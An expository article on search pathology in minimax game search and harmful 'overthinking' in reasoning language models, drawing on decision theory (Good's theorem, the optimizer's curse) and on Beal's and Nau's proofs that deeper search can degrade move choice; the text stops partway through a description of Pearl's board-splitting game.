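# Search pathology and overthinking: when more deliberation makes decisions worse

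## What it means for more thinking to make a decision worse

Deliberation is the computation an agent devotes to a decision before acting. A chess program deliberates by searching through possible moves and replies, and a language model trained for reasoning does so by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Deliberation usually improves the decision. Search pathology, or lookahead pathology, is an exception from game playing and planning in which a program searches further ahead and its decisions get worse on average. Researchers have reported something similar in language models, where a model reasons for longer and answers less accurately. They tend to call this "overthinking".

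Neither search pathology nor overthinking is the normal case. Mitja Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* describes the puzzle that started research on search pathology. Game programs play better the deeper they search, but the first mathematical models of such programs implied that they should play worse. Research on overthinking uses terms more loosely. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses "overthinking" for two different problems, long answers that waste effort on trivial questions and long answers that turn out wrong.

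### Levelling off, net loss and harm

When people say that a system thinks too much, they may mean that its accuracy has begun to level off (diminishing returns), that its accuracy is still rising but the gain is worth less than the extra thinking costs (net loss), or that its accuracy is falling (harm). The table gives invented figures for three systems that answer the same questions. A token is the chunk of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model writes at each step. Suppose a right answer is worth one dollar and every thousand tokens cost one cent. One percentage point of accuracy is then worth one cent per question on average, and going from 2,000 tokens to 4,000 costs two cents.

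| | Accuracy at 1,000 tokens | At 2,000 | At 4,000 | Last doubling, after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 60% | 75% | 79% | gain of 2 cents |
| Net loss | 60% | 65% | 66% | loss of 1 cent |
| Harm | 60% | 70% | 64% | loss of 8 cents |

Only harm counts as search pathology or harmful overthinking. Unlike net loss, harm would remain if computation were free. The net loss in the table would become a gain of one cent, but the system that suffers harm would still lose six cents on every question. For this reason, decision quality here means how good the chosen act or answer is, excluding the cost of choosing it.

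Time spent thinking can have drawbacks of its own. A chess player who spends ten minutes on one move has ten fewer for the rest of the game, and a driver who plans a route for too long may hit the evening traffic. These losses may be a good reason to stop thinking, but they don't show that thinking led to a worse choice, since the driver may still have picked the best route available.

### Harm on average and harm in a single case

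Take 100 chess positions. A shallow search finds the right move in 60 of them and a deeper search in 70. It does not follow that the deeper search kept all 60 of the earlier successes. It may have corrected 18 wrong choices and spoiled 8 right ones, since

change in accuracy = share of decisions corrected − share of decisions spoiled.

In each of the 8 spoiled positions, more thinking made the decision worse. Deeper search is still the better choice for anyone who has to pick one of the two methods in advance. Almost any fallible method will spoil some decisions when it runs longer, unless all the mistakes it then makes are on cases it already got wrong. Search pathology means that, on average, more thinking spoils more decisions than it corrects.

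In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) define overthinking for each question individually. They cut a model's written reasoning at each line break, make the model answer from the part written so far, and note the first point at which that answer is right. If the final answer is also right, everything after that point is verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens without changing the outcome. If the final answer is wrong, the overthinking is harmful. They report the share of all test questions on which the model overthinks harmfully.

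In one of their results, reasoning raised average accuracy even though the model often had a right answer and lost it. The researchers tested the language model Qwen3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. It got 37.0% right when forced to answer at once and 55.8% right with its usual reasoning, a gain of 18.8 percentage points. Yet on 22.1% of the questions, the model showed harmful overthinking: it had a right answer available at some point in its reasoning and ended with a wrong one. This figure is not quite the "share spoiled" of the formula above, because it may include questions on which the right answer first turned up midway, so that an immediate answer would have been wrong too. A rate of this kind counts losses and leaves out gains, so it cannot replace a comparison of average accuracy at two lengths of reasoning.

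Whether deeper search makes decisions worse on average also depends on how their quality is measured. In *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search*, Bulitko (2003) uses the probability of taking the optimal action and finds that deeper lookahead need not raise it. That measure treats small and disastrous errors alike. A deeper search might choose the best move less often but avoid more blunders, and so score worse on this measure while achieving a better average outcome.

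### Looking ahead in a game

The older research concerns minimax, the standard way for a program to choose a move in a game for two players who take turns. The program assumes that each side will always pick what is best for itself. Suppose that the player to move has two moves, A and B, and that the opponent has two replies to each. After A, the replies lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to the first player. After B, they lead to positions worth 2 and 9. The opponent wants the first player to do badly, and so would answer A with the reply worth 3 and B with the reply worth 2. Move A is therefore worth 3, move B is worth 2, and the program plays A:

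max( min(3, 5), min(2, 9) ) = max(3, 2) = 3.

The 9 doesn't affect the choice, because the opponent would never allow it. Programmers call the positions at the bottom of such a tree leaves. They call the numbers that the program carries up from the leaves, here 3 and 2, backed-up values. At every level the program takes the minimum where the opponent moves and the maximum where its own side moves.

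If the game ended after those two moves, the four leaf values would be exact, and minimax would choose correctly against a perfect opponent. Most games last much longer. The branching factor, which is the number of moves available at each position, is 2 in this example. In a game where it is 30, looking four moves ahead produces 30⁴ = 810,000 leaves. A program usually cannot search to the end, so it needs an evaluation function, a rule for judging the positions where it stops (Hsu (2025), *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, university lecture slides). Shannon (1950) proposed one for chess, together with minimax, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, an early paper on the subject. For a few games, such as Nim, a formula gives the exact value of every position, so searching deeper adds nothing. In chess, the evaluation function only estimates a position's value.

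Search depth is the number of moves a program looks ahead before it applies the evaluation function. In the example above, a search of depth one would skip the opponent's replies and evaluate the positions after A and B directly. Suppose it estimates 4 for A and 6 for B, and so plays B. A search of depth two estimates the four leaves at 3, 5, 2 and 9, backs the values up, and plays A.

Which search is right depends on the errors in the estimates. If the four leaf estimates are accurate, the deeper search has corrected a mistake. But suppose the leaf estimated at 2 is really worth 4, and the other three estimates are accurate. Then B is worth 4 and A only 3, so the shallow search chose the right move and the deeper search rejected it because of one underrated leaf. This can happen easily because taking the minimum selects the reply that looks worst, and a reply may look worst only because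 the function has underrated it. Taking the minimum can also hide an error. If the function had rated the 9 as a 7, nothing would have changed.

A single tree doesn't show what happens on average. A deeper search relies on more estimates, and on estimates of different positions, and researchers disagree about whether the errors grow or shrink as they move up the tree.

Programs can also use lookahead when there is no opponent. A program that steers a character across the map of a computer game may explore only the area around the character, estimate the distance from the edge of that area to the goal, and move towards the most promising point on the edge. *Thinking Too Much* (Luštrek and Bulitko, 2008) describes this kind of search and the general belief that looking further ahead improves its decisions. The program chooses every step itself, so it looks for the shortest route without considering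 an opponent's replies. As in search against an opponent, its choice rests on estimates made at the edge of what it has explored.

### Reasoning models and their budgets

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Researchers measure how much it has deliberated by counting the tokens in this reasoning, called reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models write anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. OpenAI doesn't show developers these tokens, but it bills for them as output.

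Token count is only a rough equivalent of search depth. A minimax program applies the same procedure at depth six as at depth four, but a language model that writes twice as much may check its work, try a second approach, repeat itself or abandon a correct answer. The token count does not distinguish between these.

Developers can change how much a model thinks in several ways, each with different effects. With an effort setting, they ask for more or less thinking without fixing a quantity. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level. At any given level, the models still spend fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for the Claude models, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting also affects everything else the model writes, including its calls to outside tools such as a search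 engine. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at the lowest level, and at the highest it always thinks, with no limit on depth.

A thinking budget is the maximum number of reasoning tokens a developer lets a model use. The model might not use all of them, especially when the maximum is above 32,000, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking* (2025). Several newer Claude models no longer accept such budgets and take an effort level instead, as Amazon Web Services' *Adaptive thinking* explains. A cap on total output is cruder because it can stop the model while it is still reasoning, and the developer may then pay for the tokens and get no answer. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first.

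Other factors can distort a test of whether longer reasoning helps or harms. If a tight cap cuts a model off before it answers and the test scores the blank as an error, short reasoning will look worse than it is. If a higher effort level also brings more web searches, a change in accuracy may come from the searches. And if the model chooses its own length, a long answer may just mean the question was hard.

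The companies' own advice touches on all three claims in the table. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic writes that the "high" level already provides most of the gain in capability, and that "max" costs more than the level below it, often for only a small gain. This means diminishing returns and, for many users, a net loss. For the older Claude Opus 4.7, the company adds that "max" can lead to overthinking on some tasks, such as those that require output in a fixed structure. Overthinking here could mean worse answers or just longer ones, and Anthropic gives no measurements, so the remark is weak evidence of harm.

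### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof shows that deeper search does worse in every game tree that meets certain assumptions. It cannot show that chess meets them, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. Luštrek compares two models of minimax. In the first, a position is either won or lost, and the evaluation function misclassifies it with a fixed probability. In the second, positions have values on a continuous scale, and the function's estimate is off by a random amount. Deeper search makes decisions worse in the first model and better in the second.

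Simulation is more flexible, because a researcher can generate artificial trees whose true values are known and change one feature at a time. Experiments can then test whether real games resemble these trees. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) reports simulations on several kinds of synthetic tree, followed by tests on two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The tests confirmed the trends from the simulations, and each of the three games had situations in which looking ahead did harm. These games are small enough for a computer to work out the right move for comparison, but applying the results to full chess takes further argument, because the experiments didn't test it.

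Researchers can test whether longer reasoning makes a language model less accurate by giving the same model the same questions and varying how long it reasons. If accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer (called inverse scaling), that is good evidence that the longer reasoning caused the drop, at least for that model, those tasks and that way of lengthening the reasoning. The experiment may not explain why.

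Correlations between reasoning length and accuracy are much easier to collect, but also to misread. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which wrong answers have longer reasoning than right ones. But a model might write 500 tokens on easy questions and get 90% of them right, and write 5,000 on hard questions and get 50% right. In the pooled results, wrong answers would have longer reasoning on average, yet limiting the model to 500 tokens on the hard questions might lower its accuracy on them from 50% to 30%.

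Caldarella and colleagues analyse partial reasoning, which lets them follow a single answer over time and find where a right answer was lost. A comparison of averages cannot do this. However, to get an answer early, the researchers add a sentence in which the model appears to announce that it has suddenly found the solution. The answer that follows may be one the model was already likely to give, or it may be a lucky guess, and a single answer is not enough to tell which. Stopping at the first right answer also requires knowing which answer is right.

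This evidence bears on how much deliberation a rational agent should want. If deliberation itself causes the harm, a rational agent would sometimes have reason to turn down further computation even when it takes no time or other resources. If the harm comes from particular methods, such as backing up unreliable estimates through minimax or training a model that does not stop at a good answer, the agent should want the computation and a better way to use it. The method is at fault if some other use of the same computation removes the harm. Even then, an agent that is stuck with a flawed method may do best to stop early.

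## Whether free computation can have negative value

By a standard argument in decision theory, a rational agent should never refuse free information. If the argument extends to free computation, the agent should never refuse that either, and any harm from further thinking must come from how the agent thinks or uses the results. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known version in a 1967 note. He proved that an agent who can learn something for free before choosing should expect to do at least as well as one who chooses immediately. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms finds earlier versions in L. J. Savage's work of 1954 and in Frank Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note from the 1920s that was not published until 1990.

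### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can take a safe option that always pays 0.6, or a risky option that pays either 1 or nothing with equal probability. The risky option is worth 0.5 on average, so an agent who must choose now takes the safe one. Now offer the agent a free test that correctly predicts the risky option's outcome 80% of the time, whichever outcome that is. Half the time the test is favourable. The risky option is then worth 0.8, and the agent takes it. The rest of the time the risky option is worth only 0.2, and the agent stays with the safe one. With the test, the expected payoff is

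0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, which is 0.1 here. This gain is an average, and in 10% of such bets the test leads the agent to give up the safe 0.6 and get nothing.

Good's proof covers any number of acts and any number of possible results. Write Uₐ for the utility of act a, meaning how good its outcome is for the agent, and E for an average weighted by the agent's probabilities. An agent who chooses now gets the highest expected utility that any single act offers. An agent who waits can choose a different act for each result. The theorem is that

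E[ maxₐ E(Uₐ | result) ] ≥ maxₐ E(Uₐ).

The expectation of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations. The act that looks best before the result comes in is still available afterward, so whatever the result is, the best act given that result is at least as good. Averaging over all the results preserves the inequality. The two quantities are equal if the original act would remain a best choice whatever the result, and otherwise the information has positive value.

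A poor test is therefore worthless to the agent in the bet, but it does no harm. If the test is 60% accurate, a favourable result makes the risky option worth 0.6, the same as the safe one. If the test is less accurate than that, an agent who knows its accuracy ignores a favourable result and still collects 0.6 from the safe option.

Things go differently if the agent trusts the test at 80% and the test is really a coin flip. The agent still takes the risky option half the time, but the option is then worth only 0.5:

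0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55.

The agent would have done better without the test, even though it followed every step of Good's argument and expected 0.7 by its own probabilities. The theorem describes what an agent should expect given its probabilities, but doesn't guarantee that those probabilities are right. The loss comes from misjudging the signal. Another agent could receive the same results, know that they came from a coin flip, and still collect 0.6.

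The proof also has less obvious assumptions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false" when stated without them. One is that gathering the information does not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates this with a film comedy in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. Another is that the agent is certain it will revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates his beliefs perfectly and then picks the worst option. If he knows this about himself, he has good reason to avoid information.

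However, *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to uncertain evidence, which raises or lowers the probability of a claim without settling it. This matters because a computation often gives only an uncertain answer.

### From information to computation

In the standard theory, an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. Such an agent would gain nothing from searching a chess position, because the rules and the position already determine the best move. Savage, whose version of decision theory Good used, recognized this difficulty. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) recounts his point that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize was worth.

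*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives another example. A secret number, worth a million dollars to whoever learns it, is locked in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. By the usual calculation, learning the first 20 digits is worth nothing, because it doesn't change the probability of any secret number. But people would pay for those digits, because they cut the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million.

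To apply Good's argument here, a theory has to let an agent be uncertain about facts that logic already settles. Philosophers often credit Ian Hacking's 1967 reply to Savage, published in the same journal issue, with first suggesting "impossible worlds" for this purpose. These are states of affairs that logic rules out but the agent has not. Halpern and Pass use the same device. If an agent cannot tell whether a large number is prime, their model includes a state in which it is prime and another in which it is not, although one is mathematically impossible. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a single mind by several sets of probabilities, each tied to different conditions of choice. As the agent's attention shifts, more obvious logical facts become available to it.

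Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thinking alone. For example, an agent might assign a probability of 0.1 to each possible value of a remote digit of π, run a program, and then assign nearly all its probability to one value. If the agent treats the program's output like an experimental result, the value of the computation is the expected gain in decision quality from running it, here before subtracting the time or resources used.

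Icard works through a case of this kind that he adapts from Hacking. A scientist has to report whether the chance of ice on the roads is high enough to justify spreading chemicals. A report of ice has a value of 15 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong. A report of no ice has a value of 10 if right and −25 if wrong. Without calculating, the scientist thinks both equally likely and does best to report ice, at an expected value of −2.5. An attempt at an exact calculation has a 60% chance of failing, a 20% chance of pointing to ice and a 20% chance of pointing to no ice, and either answer is 90% reliable. If the calculation fails, the scientist simply reports ice as before. The expected value with the calculation is

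0.6 × (−2.5) + 0.2 × 11.5 + 0.2 × 6.5 = 2.1.

The calculation therefore raises the expected value by 4.6, not counting its cost. Calculating is better than stopping only if that cost is less than 4.6.

Skyrms shows that the argument requires little of the thinking itself, which may be a calculation, a flash of insight or something the agent couldn't describe. The agent only has to meet what he calls condition M. Under this condition, if the agent learned that thinking would bring its probability for a claim to 0.8, it would already accept 0.8 as the right probability. Its present probability must then equal the average of the probabilities it might end up with. In the bet, the probability of a win for the risky option starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. If p is the probability of a win, the best choice is worth 0.6 or p, whichever is greater. Plotted against p, this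 value is flat until p reaches 0.6 and then bends upward, so averaging its values at 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.7, more than the 0.6 at the midpoint. In any decision, the curve for the value of the best choice never bends downward, so the average is never less than the value at the midpoint. This step holds whether a test or thought moved the probability.

Some thinking fails condition M. For example, an agent might look only for reasons in favour of the risky option and know that it will reach a probability of 0.8 whatever the facts are. Its present probability is 0.5, but the average of the probabilities it expects to reach is 0.8, so it should not let this thinking guide its choice. Skyrms's example is Ulysses, who expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe and arranged beforehand to keep himself from acting on that belief.

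Condition M still concerns only what the agent expects. For more computation not to lower the actual average payoff, the agent must judge the reliability of every possible output correctly, so that it chooses the act that does best on average in the cases where that output appears. Halpern and Pass describe a bet in which an agent wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. Suppose an agent that has no idea of the answer, and would otherwise pass, runs an algorithm that it trusts at 90%. It expects to make $800. If the algorithm is right only 45% of the time, perhaps because someone has picked numbers that defeat its shortcuts, the agent loses $100 on average. A reliable estimate of the algorithm's accuracy would have prevented the loss.

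The agent must also be free to keep its earlier choice, which requires remembering what it learned earlier. Suppose a shallow search picks the better of two moves 70% of the time and a deeper search 65% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A program that discards the shallow result and plays the deeper one drops from 70% to 65% accuracy. An agent that remembers both results, and knows how accurate each search is, follows the shallow search whenever they disagree and stays at 70%. Good's theorem applies only to the agent, because the program discards earlier information when it gains more.

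A policy of always thinking one step further may leave an agent worse off even when each step is free. Skyrms describes a demon who predicts which of two boxes an agent will take and puts money in the other one. Whenever the agent is about to take box A, box B looks better, and whenever it is about to take box B, box A looks better. An agent that always uses each new piece of information before choosing may never choose, and so gets neither box. Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing later, so it cannot justify a policy that might lead to no choice.

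### Taking estimates at face value

Suppose now that an agent always takes the option with the highest estimated value, treating its estimates as the true values. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that such an agent should expect the option it chooses to be worth less, on average, than its estimate. In the paper's simplest example, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each worth exactly zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours options that the agent has overrated.

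An agent can overestimate the value of an option and still be right to choose it. In the example the agent loses nothing, because all three options are equally good. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaces figures that came from an error in their simulation, gives results for options that differ. When the true values are 1 apart, the chosen option is worth 0.54 less than its estimate on average, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are 2 apart, the average shortfall drops to 0.21 and the agent picks the best option 92% of the time. If the errors are equally large for every option and the agent has no other reason to prefer one, choosing the option with the highest estimate is still the best it can do.

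The inflated estimates do cause harm when the agent compares them with a value it knows accurately. For example, an agent might choose between a safe option that is certainly worth 0.5 and several risky options that are all truly worth zero. If it estimates the risky options with the same errors as before, it gives up the safe one whenever any risky estimate is above 0.5.

| Risky options estimated | Chance of giving up the safe option | Average payoff |
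|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.01 |

Each additional estimate is free and unbiased, yet the decisions get steadily worse. The agent violates the conditions of Good's theorem by treating an estimate of 0.6 as the option's true value. Minimax programs do something similar when they back up leaf estimates as though they were exact.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose the agent knows that risky options of this kind have true values that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. If its estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, it should multiply each estimate by

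0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2.

An estimate now has to be above 2.5 before the risky option looks better than the safe one. With this correction, looking at more options cannot lower the expected payoff. The correction can also change the ranking of options when some estimates are less reliable than others. If true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.4, while an estimate of 1.5 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2. The agent should therefore take the second option, even though its original estimate was lower.

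The correction requires reasonable estimates of how large the errors are and how much the true values vary. An agent that underestimates its errors will correct too little and may still do worse by computing more. A program's designer can often measure the errors on past cases, but they may be larger or smaller on a new kind of problem.

### When a rational agent might refuse

The coin-flip test and the inflated estimates both involve a mistake. In other cases, an agent may refuse free information without misjudging anything, because it chooses in a way that Good's proof does not cover.

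Lara Buchak, a philosopher, argued in 2010 that an agent who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may rationally avoid free evidence. In the theory that she defends, risk-weighted expected utility, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. A cautious agent might square the chance. It would then value the risky option in the original bet at 0.5² = 0.25 and take the safe one at 0.6. After a favourable result from the 80% test, it would value the risky option at 0.8² = 0.64 and take it. Seen from the start, then, accepting the test means a 10% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of 0.6 and a 40% chance of 1. The agent values this at

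0.9² × 0.6 + 0.4² × 0.4 = 0.55,

which is less than 0.6. It would rather not know.

This exception also applies to computation, since a calculation that is 80% reliable offers the same chances as the test. But the average payoff still rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so the exception doesn't show that computation makes the average outcome worse. The agent refuses the calculation because it cares about more than the average.

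Some theorists think that an agent with very little evidence should hold imprecise probabilities, meaning a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Icard notes that Kadane and colleagues (2008) found situations in which such an agent would pay to avoid information. For example, suppose the agent can choose between a bet that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and a safe option that pays 0.4. It values the bet at 0.5 and takes it. Now someone offers to reveal whether the coin "matches" an unrelated claim, meaning that the coin is heads and the claim is true, or the coin is tails and the claim is false. The agent's probability for the claim covers the whole range from 0 to 1. If the two match, heads is as probable as the claim, and if they don't, heads is as probable as the claim's being false. Either way, the agent's probability for heads spreads from 0.5 to the whole range. If it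 judges each option by its worst case, it now values the bet at 0 and takes the 0.4.

Here the free information lowers the average payoff from 0.5 to 0.4. The same could happen with a computation, since a bounded agent might not want to assign a precise probability to an unproved mathematical claim. But the loss depends on the worst-case rule. An agent that assigned the claim any single probability would expect to get at least 0.5 with the same information. Whether worst-case caution is rational is disputed, and a defender of the rule would have to accept that following it can mean refusing free information.

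Good's theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news of performing it would be. Skyrms illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000, and a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects the agent to take the closed box alone. An evidential agent does take it alone, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. But if the agent looked inside first, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. So the agent refuses a free look, and it would refuse a free calculation of the box's contents for the same reason. Skyrms finds that Good's theorem holds in causal decision theory, which rates acts by what they bring about.

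A final exception arises when other people know what an agent has learned, or merely that it has learned something. Suppose a painting is equally likely to be genuine or fake. A genuine one is worth 80 to its owner and 100 to a buyer, and a fake is worth nothing to either. If neither knows which it is, the buyer might offer 45, and the owner, who values the painting at 40 on average, would accept. Now suppose the buyer learns that the owner has had a free test done but cannot prove the result. An owner who knew that the painting was genuine would not sell for less than 80, and the buyer will not pay 80 for a painting that may be fake. So there is no sale, and the owner keeps a painting worth 40 on average. A secret test would have been valuable, because the owner could have sold the painting for 45 if it was fake and kept it if it was genuine. The known test does harm because it changes the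 buyer's offer, and the owner cannot restore the old offer by ignoring the result.

Free computation can also hurt a player when others know about it. A negotiator known to have a powerful pricing model may get worse offers than one known to be guessing. But this cannot explain the search pathology that Nau, Luštrek and colleagues found in small games, because they judged each program's choice against the correct move for the position, which does not depend on whether an opponent knows how far the program searched.

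## Proofs that deeper minimax search can be less reliable

Two researchers independently discovered search pathology at the end of the 1970s, when each tried to work out how much a program gains by searching deeper. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University suggested that Dana Nau, a doctoral student at Duke University, investigate when searching n + 1 levels of a game tree is better than searching n. In his dissertation, *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees*, Nau (1979) proved that on infinitely many trees, deeper search makes the choice of move more and more random. In 1980, Don Beal, a lecturer at the University of London, published a simpler calculation of how much more reliable a backed-up value is than a direct evaluation. In his model, the backed-up value was less reliable. An edited version appears in Beal's *The Nature of Minimax Search* (1999). Luštrek credits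 Beal with the discovery in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, but Nau's dissertation is a year older.

### Beal's model

In Beal's model, every position has the same number of moves, b, and is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is, assuming perfect play from then on. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent; otherwise it is lost. The values of sibling positions, meaning those reached by one move from the same parent, are independent.

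Beal keeps the share of lost positions, k, the same at every level of the tree, so that a calculation for one level also applies to the next. Since a position is lost only when all b of its moves lead to won positions, k has to satisfy

k = (1 − k)ᵇ.

With two moves per position, k is 38.2% and the other 61.8% of positions are won.

Now suppose the program stops its search at some level and uses an evaluation function to rate each position there as won or lost. The function is wrong 10% of the time at every level, for won and lost positions alike. The program then uses minimax to compute the values of the parent positions.

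If a parent is lost, both of its moves lead to won positions. The program rates the parent correctly only if it rates both positions correctly, which has a probability of 0.9² = 0.81. It therefore rates 19% of lost parents incorrectly.

If a parent is won, there are two cases. In 76.4% of won parents, only one move wins. The program then goes wrong if it misses the winning move and also rates the other move correctly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. (If it gets both wrong, it still rates the parent as won, by luck.) In the remaining 23.6%, both moves win, and the program goes wrong only if it misses both, with a probability of 0.01. The average for won parents is

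0.764 × 0.09 + 0.236 × 0.01 = 0.071.

The error rate over all parents is then

0.382 × 0.19 + 0.618 × 0.071 = 0.117.

The program misjudges 11.7% of these parents when it searches one level deeper, compared with 10% when it uses the evaluation function alone.

Luštrek gives exact formulas for calculating the two error rates at one level from those at the level below, and the table applies them four times. The last column considers a program that has one winning move and one losing move. It shows how often the program picks the losing move if it uses the values from each level and breaks ties at random.

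| Levels above the leaves | Errors on lost positions | Errors on won positions | Errors on all positions | Wrong choice of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 9.4% | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 20.1% | 19.3% | 19.0% |

In the last column, wrong move choices also become more common as search deepens. Beal had wondered whether he was measuring the wrong thing, since a program has to choose a move and doesn't need to know whether its position is won, but this result rules out that explanation within his model.

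### Why the errors grow

Taking a maximum or minimum tends to pick out errors, as in the optimizer's curse, whereas averaging would let them cancel. A program in a lost position will evaluate it as won if it overrates even one of its moves. With two moves there are two chances for this error, so a small error rate roughly doubles.

In a won position, a second winning move can make up for an error about the first, but 76.4% of won positions have only one winning move. A small error rate therefore falls by only about a quarter when it is carried up to a won position. Errors about lost positions affect won parents, and vice versa, so the two kinds of error alternate on the way up the tree. Over two levels, the error rate is multiplied by about 2 × 0.764 = 1.53, or 1.24 per level. Small errors would have shrunk instead if fewer than half of the won positions had only one winning move.

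Beal's own calculation uses this kind of approximation, which ignores the chance of two errors among the same siblings. For any number of moves, it comes to

error rate one level up ≈ error rate at the leaves × bk / (1 − k).

The multiplier is 1.24 for two moves per position, 1.62 for five, 1.97 for ten and 2.82 for forty. With forty moves per position, if an evaluation function were wrong once in a thousand positions, the backed-up values would be wrong almost three times as often after one level and almost eight times as often after two. The approximation works only while errors are rare compared with 1/b. At a 10% error rate and two moves per position, it gives 12.4% instead of the exact 11.7%.

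Good's theorem does not rule out this loss, because the program discards its direct estimates of the positions after each move, and those estimates are wrong only 10% of the time.

### Nau's theorem

Nau's result covers evaluation functions with more than two scores and gives the limit that decisions approach as the search gets deeper. He used trees in which every position has m + n moves. In a winnable position, exactly m moves keep the win and the other n give it away, while in a lost position every move loses. A player choosing at random in a winnable position would be right with probability m/(m + n), or one in four if m = 1 and n = 3.

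The evaluation function gives each position a whole number from 0 to some maximum. Its scores contain random errors, independent from one position to the next, and it is equally accurate at every depth. It is also symmetrical, so that it gives a position lost for one side a score of 0 as often as it gives a position won for that side the top score. Nau, in *Pathology on Game Trees*, a summary published in 1980, states the theorem. Write D(d) for the probability that a search of depth d picks a winning move when there is one. Then, for almost every evaluation function and all but finitely many values of m and n,

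D(d) → m/(m + n) as d → ∞.

In the long run, then, the program does no better than a player who picks moves at random. "Almost every" here means that a function drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being an exception. The exceptions include perfect functions, which always score a winning position above a losing one. The exceptional values of m and n depend on the function, and for m = n = 1 the dissertation proves the result for every imperfect function.

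One of Nau's examples shows how this happens. With m = n = 1, suppose the function gives a winning move the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and a losing move the same scores with those probabilities in reverse order. The table tracks each move's chance of scoring at least 2.

| Search depth | Winning move scores 2 or 3 | Losing move scores 2 or 3 | Correct choices |
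|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 62% | 40% | 63.9% |
| 5 | 60% | 50% | 56.0% |
| 7 | 64% | 60% | 52.2% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |

The gap between the two moves closes first. If x is the chance for the winning move and y the chance for the losing one, Nau shows that searching two levels deeper multiplies the gap x − y by

(1 − y)(x + y − xy).

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. In the first step they are 0.7 and 0.79, which reduces the gap from 40 percentage points to 22. The proof shows that the gap eventually vanishes for every score.

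Once x and y are nearly equal, alternating between maxima and minima pushes both towards 0 or 1. A chance of x becomes (1 − (1 − x)²)² after two levels. A chance of 38.2%, the same number as in Beal's model, stays unchanged, while higher chances rise and lower ones fall. A chance of 50%, for example, goes to 56%, then 65%, then 77%. In the end, each score is either certain to be reached or certain not to be. All the moves then have the same backed-up value, and the program has to choose among them at random.

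Nau calls the result "manic-depressive". At large odd depths, the searching player makes the last move in the search and every move looks good. At large even depths, the opponent makes the last move and every move looks bad.

The theorem does not specify how quickly this happens. One of Nau's better functions, which scores positions from 0 to 4, picks the right move 99.6% of the time at depth one, 97.2% at depth five, 83.9% at depth nine and 50.1% at depth seventeen. Deeper search can improve the choices made with a misleading function. When Nau reversed the probabilities in the table, the function was right only 25% of the time at depth one, but 48% at depth five.

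### A game played by splitting a board

Assuming that an evaluation function is equally accurate at every depth looks like a weakness, since positions are often easier to judge near the end of a game. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, tested this with a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented to study the efficiency of search methods.

The game starts with a square board that has a random 1 or 0 in each square. The first player divides the board in half with a vertical line and discards one half. The second player divides what is left in half with a horizontal line and discards one half. They take turns until a single square remains. If it contains a 1, the player who made the last move wins. If it contains a 0, the other player wins.

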